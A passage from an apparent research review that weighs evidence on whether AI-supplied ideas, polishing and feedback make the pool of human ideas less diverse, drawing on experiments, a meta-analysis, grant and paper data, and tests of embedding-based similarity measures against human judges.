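*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that showing people AI ideas made the overall pool of ideas more diverse. The 844 volunteers thought of uses for a tyre, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of trousers. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants in that group. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) replaced a few or many of these, with or without a label saying they came from AI.

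Ideas were more diverse when people saw many AI examples than when they saw none. The difference, measured with Cliff's delta, was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Cliff's delta is 0 when two groups do not differ and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. With only a few AI examples, the gain was much smaller (0.11) and appeared only without labels. Creativity scores, which came from an AI model trained on human ratings, did not differ between the groups.

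Much of this result comes from the control group, whose participants read one another's ideas. Their ideas became more alike as each chain of 20 people went on, and the distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points per person on a 100-point scale. Among people who saw many AI examples, the distance held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI's ideas interrupted a convergence already under way.

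The effect of AI ideas may depend on whether people already see each other's ideas. Suppose residents read each other's proposals on a council noticeboard and keep proposing skate parks. A few chatbot proposals would add variety. If residents write at home without seeing the board, the same chatbot proposals might make theirs more alike. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers likewise saw nobody else's ideas. The volunteers also could not ask the AI for more ideas, and nobody told them to use the ones they saw.

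Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, kept Doshi and Hauser's design but changed the source of the ideas. They had an AI model write ten characters with different backgrounds, tastes and ways of thinking, then had GPT-4o produce 30 story plots as each character. The most distinctive was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included one about learning to communicate with aliens through balloon animals. The similarity between plots was 91.0 when they repeated Doshi and Hauser's single prompt and 82.9 between plots by different characters, so the distance between plots (100 minus similarity) nearly doubled.

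They then had 97 people write stories, some with access to randomly chosen plots from this collection.

| Access to AI plots | Change in similarity, one prompt for everyone (Doshi and Hauser) | Change in similarity, ten characters (Wan and Kalman) |
|---|---|---|
| One plot | +0.87 (p < 0.001) | −0.49 (p = 0.301) |
| Up to five plots | +0.72 (p = 0.003) | −0.36 (p = 0.459) |

With only about 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so it is more informative about large ones. Based on the published figures, the two experiments' results differ by about 2.6 standard errors for one plot and 2.0 for up to five, which is probably not due to chance. One of Wan and Kalman's analyses also suggests that one plot made stories more varied than unassisted ones (p = 0.019), but a more cautious analysis of the same stories found no significant difference between the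 groups (p = 0.103).

The comparison's main weakness is that it spans two experiments. Wan and Kalman had no group that received plots from a single prompt, and they used a newer model than Doshi and Hauser. Wan and Kalman's explanation is still the most natural one. If supplied ideas make a pool less varied because everyone gets nearly the same idea, giving people different ideas should remove most of the effect.

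### Supplying a metaphor or explaining one

Unlike these experiments, one by Dong and Yakura in March 2026 compared having AI supply an idea with having AI write one up. It had 644 writers, about half of them native speakers of English. Each person wrote four metaphors, one each for a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film or programme, and a messy room. Every answer had the form "It feels like … This is because …", which separated the idea from its explanation.

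One group worked alone. GPT-4o gave a second group five metaphors with explanations, written in the first person so that people could reuse them. In the third group, people wrote their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. The survey software ended 65 sessions because the participant had switched to another window twice, a rule that made it harder to consult a chatbot secretly.

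The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic in the same group. The table shows the results for native speakers, and higher numbers mean the metaphors were more alike.

| Help from GPT-4o | Metaphor alone | Metaphor and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.548 |
| Supplied metaphors and explanations | +0.036 (p < 0.001) | +0.028 (p = 0.019) |
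| Explained the writer's own metaphor | +0.007 (p = 0.516) | +0.046 (p < 0.001) |

Metaphors were less varied when the model supplied them. The 0.036 rise in similarity amounts to a 6% fall in distance from the average. Metaphors that AI users thought of themselves were about as varied as those of people who had no AI. Across all writers who used AI, people's own metaphors were less alike than the supplied ones by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.052).

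Non-native speakers followed the same pattern, with similarity of 0.398 without AI, 0.451 with supplied metaphors and 0.409 with explanations. Without AI, their metaphors were more varied than native speakers', and Dong and Yakura stress that this difference became undetectable when the model supplied the ideas. The gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but the test of whether supplied ideas affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.284).

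In the appendix, the model's instructions for non-native speakers in the explanation group call for metaphors as well as explanations. This is probably a copying mistake, because those writers' results look nothing like those of people who received metaphors, but it is still a reason to rely more on the native speakers' results.

The finding that explanations left the metaphors diverse is weaker evidence than it looks. Writers in that group chose their metaphor before the model offered anything, and the model was instructed not to hint at one. When Dong and Yakura compared only the metaphors, both groups had therefore thought of them unaided, so similar diversity was to be expected. The result does show that reading the model's explanations for one metaphor did not noticeably make writers' later metaphors more alike.

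With the explanations included (right-hand column), distance within the group that had thought of its own metaphors fell by 0.046, or 10%. This was at least as large as the fall in the group that had received metaphors, and the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). Dong and Yakura conclude that polishing leaves ideas diverse but pushes their expression toward a common style.

Shared style probably accounts for part of the 0.046, but the explanations may also share content. Suppose one writer compares a boring class to a traffic jam and another compares it to a dripping tap. If the model explains both by saying that time seems to stop, the two answers share a reason as well as a style. The experiment can't show how much comes from each. Rewriting all the explanations in one plain style, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with product ideas, would give a rough estimate.

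Independent raters scored native speakers 3.2 points higher on a 100-point scale for aptness and clarity when the model explained their metaphor, about the same gain as when it supplied metaphors (3.1 points). The explanations did not measurably raise non-native speakers' scores. Supplied metaphors raised native speakers' novelty scores more than explanations did (4.8 points compared with 2.9).

### Who thinks of it, who drafts it and who finishes it

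Nguyen and colleagues divided the work into having ideas, drafting an answer, and finalizing it. They tested six ways of assigning these stages to a person or an AI on eight tasks. Four tasks required a creative scientific hypothesis, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one, and four required a very short story containing three given words. They collected about 50 answers for each way of working on each task.

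In the basic version, the AI was always the same model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers measured diversity with embeddings of the complete final answers.

| Way of working | Ideas | Draft | Final version | Diversity if everyone works this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Person | Person | Person | The baseline |
| Copying the AI's answer | AI | AI | AI | By far the lowest |
| Editing the AI's draft | AI | AI | Person | Below the baseline |
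| AI finalizes a person's draft | Person | Person | AI | Below the baseline |
| AI writes up a person's ideas | Person | AI | AI | Below that of people writing up the AI's ideas |
| Person writes up the AI's ideas | AI | Person | Person | Above the baseline for hypotheses, slightly below it for stories |

The last row conflicts with the simple lesson of the metaphor experiment, that AI-supplied ideas reduce diversity. Diversity fell little or not at all when people received the AI's ideas and did their own writing, and the pool was less diverse when people came up with the ideas and the AI did the writing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that pools generally stay more diverse when a person produces the final answer.

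Part of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments arises because Nguyen's team compared complete answers. When Dong and Yakura also included the explanations, answers from the group that had its own ideas but let the AI explain them were at least as similar to one another as answers from the group that had received ideas. Texts become more alike when an AI writes most of the words, whoever had the idea. The results still differ on whether supplied ideas make the pool of ideas less varied when people write them up themselves.

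The form of the supplied ideas may explain that. Nguyen's team had the AI give phrases of three to five words, and the person had to turn one or more of them into a hypothesis or a story. Dong and Yakura's model supplied complete metaphors that people could submit unchanged. A resident who reads "moonlit reeds" could end up proposing a bog garden, a poetry trail or a bat sanctuary, while one who reads a finished paragraph about a bog garden will probably submit a bog garden. Anderson and colleagues gave the same explanation for the Oblique Strategies cards. No experiment has tested it by offering people the same ideas in both finished and unfinished form, and the two AI studies also used different tasks and embedding models.

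In a smaller test, people who sorted answers by meaning also found about as many different hypotheses when the AI had supplied the ideas as when it hadn't. This makes it less likely that Nguyen's measure missed shared ideas because people described them in their own words. Embeddings can miss such overlap, as the two fitness ideas about eating fruit showed. The smaller test did not include the settings in which the AI wrote up or finalized a person's work, and nobody has checked whether the loss of diversity in those settings is a loss of ideas.

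The AI may have done more than polish people's hypotheses. It was instructed to "edit or adapt" each hypothesis as it wanted and to aim for something novel and surprising, so it may have turned a modest hypothesis about clouds into one about dark matter. Some of the AI's own answers about the vanishing stars featured a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

### Varying the AI

Nguyen's team retested the five ways of working that involve AI, this time with a more varied AI that drew on five models from different companies and took on a randomly chosen character each time. Diversity rose most where the AI did most of the work. Measured as a share of the human baseline, it rose by 44% for hypotheses and 46% for stories when people copied the AI's answers, and by 13% to 18% when the AI finalized a person's draft or wrote up a person's ideas. When people wrote up the AI's ideas,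 little diversity had been lost in the first place, and it fell by 2% for hypotheses and rose by 8% for stories.

Characters alone, with a single model, accounted for more than half of the gain from copying, which supports Wan and Kalman's result. Their approach is easy to implement because it needs only a different instruction for each person. But those instructions would have to be assigned automatically, because a resident who types a question into an ordinary chatbot has no reason to ask for a character like Carlos from the Caribbean.

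### When people choose whether to use the AI

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who got help, although the story writers in Doshi and Hauser's and Wan and Kalman's experiments could decline it. In a further test with GPT-5.4 by Nguyen and colleagues, people read a short description of the hypothesis task and then chose whether to accept the AI's help. About 50 people faced each choice. The table gives diversity and quality as multiples of the level without AI. The predicted figures come from mixing answers by people who had no AI with answers by people who had to use it or, for copying, with the AI's own answers.

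| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity (predicted) | Quality (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI's answer | 50% | 0.84 (0.83) | 1.24 (1.31) |
| Edit the AI's draft | 53% | 0.94 (0.91) | 1.03 (1.11) |
| Write up the AI's ideas | 67% | 1.05 (1.04) | 0.95 (1.05) |

The diversity figures match the predictions. The equation for partial adoption implies that they should if people who accept help resemble those who decline it. Quality was lower than predicted in all three cases. This may be because the two groups differ in some way that affects quality, or because having a choice changes how people work. The quality scores are also rough, since usually only one person rated each answer.

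Half of the people declined a finished answer from the AI. More people accepted ideas, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, it is good news for the council, because the kind of help people preferred did not make the pool of ideas less diverse. But these people were taking part in a short paid study on hypotheses about stars, and residents with a deadline and no interest in the topic may choose differently.

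### Starting alone or starting with the AI

In most of these experiments, whether AI polishes or supplies ideas depends on when people can use it, because someone who already has an idea can keep it. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of timing with 60 people, who had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after writing at least three arguments.

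People who used GPT-4 from the start wrote arguments that overlapped more with the ones it gave them (0.90 against 0.65 on the researchers' scale, p = 0.006). They also wrote fewer arguments, an average of 3.9 against 5.6, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). They felt less ownership of the result, and their confidence in their own creativity fell during the task.

Part of the difference in overlap with the AI follows from the design, as it did with the metaphors, because someone who must write three arguments alone will usually have three that did not come from the AI. The variety within each person's own list did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.189). If the AI gives everyone similar arguments, less overlap with it should mean less overlap between people, but Qin and colleagues did not compare different people's arguments.

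In a study by Anderson and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants typed in several ideas of their own before turning to ChatGPT. Their ideas were no less alike than those of participants who went to it directly. This is some evidence that starting alone is not enough to keep ideas diverse, but participants chose how to begin, and the two groups were small.

### What carries over to feedback

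In both feedback and polishing, the person's idea comes first. But Dong and Yakura's writers kept their metaphors because the model only offered explanations, whereas feedback invites people to change the idea itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feedback avoids making ideas more alike. A resident who reads that a skate park will flood may drain the basin, put a roof over it, or give up and propose a garden. The experiment didn't test which of these residents would choose, or whether they would all choose the same one.

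The contrast between finished and unfinished ideas probably carries over, which suggests that a hint like "think about who comes here in winter" will narrow a pool of ideas less than a complete paragraph about a winter ice rink. But Maier and colleagues' suggestions were much closer to the complete paragraph, and they did not reliably narrow the pool in either experiment, so the task seems to matter too.

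Similar wording should be a smaller problem with feedback than with polishing, because the person still writes the text. Some similarity will remain, because many people will paste a sentence of the chatbot's advice into their proposal. How much this matters depends on what the ideas are for. A council can build a cinema whatever the style of the proposal, but wording is a large part of the value of a story or an advertisement.

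The only direct comparison between feedback and heavier help comes from the advertising experiment that used a model as either a ghostwriter or a sounding board. Wan and Kalman report that the ads became 60% more similar when the model wrote them and 32% more similar when it reviewed what people had written, so feedback increased similarity about half as much as ghostwriting did. Percentage increases look large when similarity starts low, and the figures do not separate the ads' ideas from their wording. But they suggest that AI feedback can make ads more alike even when people do the writing.

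In the metaphor experiment, Dong and Yakura also had three language models rank a sample of the metaphors and compared the rankings with those of human raters. The models' rankings matched one another fairly well (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.87) but matched the human rankings poorly (0.31 to 0.38). Lyu and colleagues' results implied a similar pattern for AI judges of workplace ideas. Two of the three models also strongly favoured metaphors from the group that had received the AI's ideas and marked down those from the group that had thought of their own ideas and let the AI explain them. The human raters did not share this preference. If such a model scored drafts, it would reward the writers whose metaphors were most alike.

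Nguyen and colleagues did not study a setting in which a person writes a draft, reads the AI's comments and then revises the draft without the AI touching the text. The closest settings they studied were the AI finalizing a person's draft and people writing up the AI's ideas, and these had different effects on diversity. Feedback should narrow a pool of ideas less than supplying finished answers does, at least in a single round. But people usually receive supplied ideas once, at the start, whereas they can ask for feedback after every revision. If each round moved everyone a tenth of the way toward the same target, three rounds would shrink the distances between ideas to 73% of what they were, while a single move of a quarter of the way would shrink them to 75%.

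## What pooled studies and real-world data show

A single short experiment covers one task and a few hundred people at most. Researchers can get a broader picture by pooling many experiments or by studying essays, grant applications and papers that people wrote for their own purposes. Data from this real-world writing cover far more people but contain much less information about what the AI did for them.

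### Pooling the experiments

The meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a statistically significant pooled effect of *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this means a typical AI user's work is closer to the rest of the pool than the work of about 63% of people without AI, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

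Each study contributed about three results on average, and results from the same study tend to be similar. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error in each result from differences within a study and differences between studies. They report that the effect remained in further checks and that publication bias (journals' tendency to prefer positive findings) does not explain it. But the average effect combines different measures, because many studies compared embeddings and others had experts rate the variety of meanings.

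The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may rely more on the ones the AI proposes. The council's question about its empty swimming pool is a defined problem, so it belongs in the group where the effect was stronger. The pattern also fits the experiment by Ashkinaze's team, in which AI examples made people's uses for objects more varied. Still, studies of different tasks probably differed in other ways, such as the model and the instructions.

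Some of the evidence comes from quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not create by random assignment. They include comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. PsyPost reports a small but significant loss of diversity in these studies, though other changes in the same years, such as in artistic fashion, could have contributed. De Rooij and Biskjaer also separately analyzed studies that gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and the similarity seemed to persist. They had few studies of either kind and treat both findings as tentative. The studies of these later tasks may include the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which case the meta-analysis is not independent support for that experiment.

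A more basic limitation is that the pooled figure does not isolate the effect of AI feedback. De Rooij and Biskjaer report differences by task and setting, but not by whether the AI supplied, polished or commented on an idea. Suppose 15 of the 19 studies involved supplied ideas, with an average effect of 0.42, and the other four involved feedback, with no effect. The overall average would be 0.33. It would also be 0.33 if supplied ideas and feedback were equally harmful.

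### Grant applications

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines US science funding, where real money is at stake. It uses about 5,700 confidential proposals that two large universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. These include unsuccessful proposals, which outsiders rarely see. The study also uses the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards. All the data are from 2021 to 2025.

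Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the researchers estimated it from word choice. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again. This gave them the typical vocabulary of human sentences and of AI-rewritten ones. They could then estimate α, the share of sentences in other abstracts that AI had modified, from

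share of sentences containing a word = (1 − α) × share in human text + α × share in AI text

Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a batch of new abstracts, then α, the estimated share of AI sentences, is 0.2. The real method uses many words and picks the α that fits them best. The estimates rose sharply from 2023, and individual abstracts formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at around 10–15% of sentences.

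Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's distinctiveness as its average cosine distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100 within each agency and year. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a distinctiveness rank about 5 points lower for NSF awards and about 4 points lower for NIH awards. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency. The analysis compares each scientist's grants with the same scientist's other grants, so lasting differences between scientists who tend to use AI and those who avoid it cannot explain the result.

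Qian and colleagues call this evidence that ideas in federal funding are already becoming homogenized, but their measure compares proposals with previously funded ones, not with one another. If the council paid for a library last year, a skate park and a fish farm might be equally distinctive this year, and so might two identical skate parks. Proposals that move toward the same average usually also move toward one another, so the measure is a reasonable but indirect clue to collective diversity.

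Because proposals are ranked within each year, the average rank is always 50, even if the whole pool has narrowed. If AI moved every proposal closer to last year's awards by the same amount, no rank would change. Ranks also don't show how large the differences between proposals are. If most abstracts lie at nearly the same distance from past awards, a very small change in meaning could move one down five places.

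Proposals with more AI involvement were also more likely to win NIH funding, by about 4 percentage points for the same move from low to high use (from 20% to 24%, for example). High-use NIH awards also led to about 5% more publications, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. At the NSF, AI use had no detectable link with either funding or publications. This difference between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, which both fund, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026). Qian suggests in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that NIH reviewers may favour incremental, feasible projects and that AI helps proposals fit that description, but he calls this speculation.

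### Did AI make the proposals less distinctive?

Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) has a causal title, but the study's design can't fully support it. Comparing scientists with themselves does not rule out self-selection, because a scientist can choose AI for some proposals and not others. Someone might write a bold proposal without AI and use ChatGPT to finish a routine one. The routine proposal would be closer to past awards even without ChatGPT.

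Errors in detecting AI text could either hide a link or create one. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* describes how "delve" became a well-known sign of AI writing, then became rarer, perhaps because authors had noticed or because newer models used it less. A detector built from GPT-3.5's vocabulary may therefore miss careful users and people with newer models, which would normally make the link look weaker than it is. But AI prose tends to be conventional, so a person who writes conventional prose about a conventional topic could get a high α and a low distinctiveness rank without using AI.

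In one check on vocabulary, Qian and colleagues removed 139 promotional words and estimated AI use (α) again. The new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.95 to 0.97. That doesn't settle whether conventional writing raises α. Grants from before ChatGPT's release could help answer that, because nearly all detections of AI use in them must be false. If α were linked to low distinctiveness in those grants too, some of the later link would probably be an artefact.

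The Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* describes a test in which researchers at the institute had AI rewrite existing abstracts while keeping their scientific content. The abstracts' position relative to other work barely changed, and the institute concludes that the convergence is happening at the level of ideas. The test is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that AI wording alone makes abstracts look similar. It doesn't show that AI changed the ideas, since scientists who use AI only for their safer proposals would produce the same pattern. It also covers only rewriting that preserves the content, and a scientist in a hurry may accept a rewrite that replaces an unusual aim with a familiar one.

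The role the AI played is the hardest thing to determine from these data. Scientists who ask a chatbot to criticize a plan and then rewrite the proposal alone leave almost no trace of AI in the wording, as do those who take an idea from a chatbot and write it up unaided. Both would count as barely using AI. If feedback does make ideas more alike, it would therefore also have affected some of the comparison group, and the gap between high and low users would understate its effect. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may use AI for ideas, reading or planning without leaving much evidence in the abstract.

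This hidden use is probably common. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The first use is idea supply, and the second includes feedback. People who sign up for such a plan are presumably keener on AI than most scientists, but a single grant application could easily involve both uses.

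### Changes across whole fields

Bao, Wu and colleagues, who had scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses, also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They turned each title and abstract into an embedding and defined a field's radius in a given year as the average distance of its papers from their average embedding.

After 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before, especially in medicine. Homogenization would appear as a shrinking radius, not a moving centre, and the paper reports narrowing only in medicine, where the radius grew briefly and then shrank. The paper's abstract is less precise and describes the spread as contracting without naming a field.

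Bao and colleagues also counted papers whose abstracts contain no null statement, meaning a statement that something has no effect or association. The share of such papers had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release. This matters for diversity because a hypothesis that a drug makes no difference is also an idea, and all the language models they tested proposed such hypotheses far less often than human authors did. Polishing is again an unlikely explanation, because the proportion of null statements stayed the same when the researchers had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts without changing the content. But readers can't tell from an abstract whether the authors expected no effect or merely found none.

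This analysis is weaker evidence about AI than the grant study, because it doesn't identify which authors used a language model. It does identify papers that have AI as a method or topic, but those were multiplying well before ChatGPT. The rest of the analysis only compares papers by date. The pandemic also fell in these years, and the rise and decline of COVID-19 research could plausibly have moved medicine's centre and changed its radius. Bao and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and the measures coarse, and say that causal claims would need data on who used AI, such as credible disclosure statements.

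In their experiments with models, hypotheses from older-style models resembled one another, but those from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were as diverse as the human authors' hypotheses. Matching the human authors may be easier than it sounds, because the human hypotheses for each paper came from a single team. If the comparison was made within each paper, it set the models against one team's list and not against what rival teams would have proposed.

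If the newer models' ideas really are that varied, something else must explain why the field is narrowing. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists narrow it themselves by choosing the probable and familiar ideas from a varied set of suggestions. But while choosing what seems most probable may well lead scientists to the same ideas, preferring hypotheses like their own work would keep them apart.

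### Where the field data and the experiments agree

The experiments and the field data mostly suggest a modest loss of variety, and both show that individuals can gain while the pool of ideas narrows. In the grant study the gain was NIH funding, and in Doshi and Hauser's experiment it was better stories. This makes the problem hard to solve by persuasion, since an applicant who gives up AI to keep the pool varied may lose funding to one who doesn't.

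The results agree less on polishing. Rewriting barely changed the grant abstracts' embeddings, but the metaphors in Dong and Yakura's study became noticeably more alike when the comparison included GPT-4o's explanations. This is probably because the AI could add more in the metaphor study, where writers received new reasons as well as new wording, while the grant test held the content fixed. The grant study also used an embedding model designed for scientific papers, which may respond less to style.

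Changes in a whole literature should be harder to detect than differences between AI users and non-users. According to the equation for partial adoption, most of the loss of diversity may come only after more than half of a field uses AI. The 39 million papers end in 2025 and include many by authors who used little or no AI, so a small change in them would be compatible with either a much larger change later or no effect of AI.

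## Do people see the differences that software measures?

Researchers who report that AI has made people's ideas more alike have usually compared embeddings without asking anyone to read the ideas. A few teams have checked such measures against human judges. The measures tend to match readers' judgments when one set of ideas is far more varied than another, but match them less well on whether two particular ideas are alike. Nobody has shown that they match for differences as small as those in the experiments on AI feedback.

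### Sorting answers into groups

Nguyen and colleagues tested their measure by having people sort answers by meaning. They made ten batches of 20 answers, one for each combination of two of their hypothesis tasks and five ways of producing answers. Three annotators separately sorted every batch, grouping answers that expressed the same or a very similar hypothesis. They could make as many groups as they liked and did not know which answers came from people and which from AI. A batch's perceived diversity was the average number of groups they made.

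Sorting 20 answers into groups takes much less work than comparing all 190 pairs. But the number of groups doesn't reflect their sizes, so a batch of 19 skate parks and one garden gets the same count as a batch with ten of each. Some people also sort more finely than others, and might separate skate parks from roller rinks. That matters less here because each annotator sorted all ten batches, so someone who makes few groups lowers every count.

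Across the ten batches, the embedding measure had a correlation of 0.98 with people's counts. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the batches, was 0.92, and the Vendi score's was equally high. The share of distinct word pairs, which reflects only wording, reached 0.39. The table shows averages over the two tasks, scaled so that answers people wrote alone equal 1.

| How the answers came about | Embedding measure | Groups people made | Distinct word pairs |
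|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied from one model | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Copied from ten models playing different characters | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| People writing up one model's ideas | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| People writing up varied models' ideas | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.99 |

Much of the 0.98 correlation comes from the second row. Annotators found fewer than two groups, on average, among 20 answers copied from one model, compared with 7.5 among answers from people alone. Almost any measure would rank those batches last. Even distinct word pairs correlate with people's counts at 0.97 across the five averages in the table, although they rank the other four rows poorly.

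A fairer test leaves out the second row. The correlation with people's counts is then −0.36 for word pairs but still 0.94 for the embedding measure. That favours embeddings, but the result rests on only four points and depends mostly on the last row. Among the other rows, the software scores answers from people alone slightly higher than answers that people built on one model's ideas (1.00 against 0.98), while the annotators rank them the other way round (1.00 against 1.02).

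The swap comes from a difference of one group. Each row adds up six counts, from three annotators on two tasks, and the totals are 45 groups for people alone and 46 for people using one model's ideas. If one annotator had merged two groups in the second row, the rows would have tied. This check is too coarse to test a gap of 2%, so the swap is no evidence that the software was wrong.

### Judging whole sets

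Researchers can also show human judges two sets and ask which is more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with research proposals written by groups of AI agents. Five PhD students in AI each compared 100 pairs of sets without knowing which system had produced them. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of comparisons, distance from the centroid in 82%, and mean pairwise distance in 81%.

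These are good results, since guessing would give 50%, but an average can hide poor performance on close comparisons. Suppose three quarters of the comparisons were obvious and the software got them all right, while the rest were so close that it did no better than chance. It would still match the majority in 87.5% of cases. Some of the differences probably were obvious, since the Vendi score ranged from 4.65 to 8.08 across the ways of organizing the agents that the study compared. All the proposals also followed one template (title, motivation, hypothesis and method), which left less room for style to distort the software's measurements than there would be in forty residents' letters.

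Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, generated sets of texts with a model, varying how randomly it picked its words. Three people compared the sets in pairs, and the researchers ranked the sets by how often each was judged more diverse. The rank correlation between these human rankings and the researchers' embedding measure was between 0.79 and 0.90, depending on the type of text.

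The human judges' rankings matched the randomness setting more closely than the software's did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 compared with 0.78 to 0.91. The two lowest correlations between people and software came from sets in which many texts had identical openings. According to Zhu and colleagues, the judges tended to ignore the openings and compare what followed, while the repeated words affected the software's score.

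### Judging one idea against another

People and software agree less consistently when people compare single ideas. Sankar and Sen (2024), in *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas*, had a chatbot generate 100 ideas for each of six design problems and used embeddings to cluster them. For each of 12 reference ideas, they picked one idea from the same cluster, one from a neighbouring cluster and one from a distant cluster. Thirty designers with more than five years' experience compared each of these with the reference and labelled it "very similar", "somewhat similar" or "very different".

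For example, one reference idea was a funnel that guides waste into the right compartment of a bin. The software placed a trash compactor in the same cluster, stackable sorting shelves in a neighbouring one, and a starter kit of reusable items far away. Across all 12 references, the designers' most common label matched the software's placement for 32 of 36 ideas. The most common label for the distant idea was always "very different". The four mismatches came from two references where the labels "very similar" and "somewhat similar" were swapped. Many of the 30 designers may still have disagreed with the most common label.

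In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where embeddings fail. They suspected that embeddings miss the similarity between ideas that work the same way but are described differently. Two of their examples are ideas for cleaning laundry with less water. One uses pressurized carbon dioxide and the other uses water near its critical point. Both clean with a pressurized fluid, but their descriptions share little vocabulary.

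Their own method has a language model split each idea into a core part and supporting parts, and record the purpose, mechanism (how it works) and implementation (the devices or materials) of each part. Software then scores the overlap between two ideas, giving the mechanism the most weight. To test the method, they used an AI model to write two variants of each of 240 source ideas, such as devices that help a home conserve energy. Three engineers per problem chose which variant was more like the source. In 233 of the 240 cases, a majority chose the same variant.

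The new method matched the majority in 87% of those cases. The best embedding method matched it in 56%, barely better than chance. The next table compares the new method with a plain embedding of the whole text on the 212 cases in which the engineers also agreed with the design of the test.

| The choice the engineers faced | New method | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Only one variant keeps the mechanism, and both change the implementation | 92% | 94% |
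| One keeps the mechanism, the other keeps the supporting part | 97% | 79% |
| One keeps the mechanism, the other keeps the implementation | 94% | 81% |
| One keeps the mechanism and implementation, the other keeps neither | 85% | 60% |
| Both keep the mechanism, and only one keeps the supporting part | 81% | 5% |
| Both keep the mechanism, and only one keeps the implementation | 69% | 3% |

Embeddings did well when the variants differed in how the idea worked. In the last two rows, they did much worse than guessing, which random error can't explain. Something about the variants must have made the embeddings give the wrong answer almost every time. The AI model may have had to reword the closest variant heavily to avoid copying the source. That might also explain the low score of 60% on what should have been the easiest choice, which surprised Yang and colleagues too.

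These percentages exaggerate how badly embeddings would do on ordinary ideas, because the researchers built the variants around the distinctions their own method draws and deliberately made most of the choices hard. The judges were also engineers. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that experts attend more to how a design works and novices more to its surface features, so residents' judgments of each other's proposals might match the embeddings more often.

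The researchers also used each method to pick ten more ideas that should add the most variety to an existing collection of 40. The same engineers rated how novel these ideas were relative to the collection on a five-point scale. The new method's picks averaged 3.37 and the embeddings' picks averaged 2.12. Apparently, an idea can be far from all the others in an embedding because of its phrasing and still seem to an engineer like one already in the collection.

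### How much do readers agree with one another?

If readers disagree about how similar two texts are, software can't be expected to match their judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well software agreed with readers and how well readers agreed with each other on 90 pairs of AI answers to open-ended requests. Three people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity and later, separately, for similarity of meaning and of form.

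Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the meaning ratings, but two people's meaning ratings correlated at only about 0.45. By the formula for averaged judges, also used for the six AI judges of creativity, a fourth reader would correlate with the average of the first three at about 0.56, somewhat better than the embedding did. When the researchers used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence, the correlation rose to 0.61, about as good as a fourth reader.

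When people saw a pair again later, they gave it the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than a point, so their disagreement with each other was not due to carelessness. Each reader seems to have a fairly stable idea of what makes two answers alike, and these ideas differ from reader to reader.

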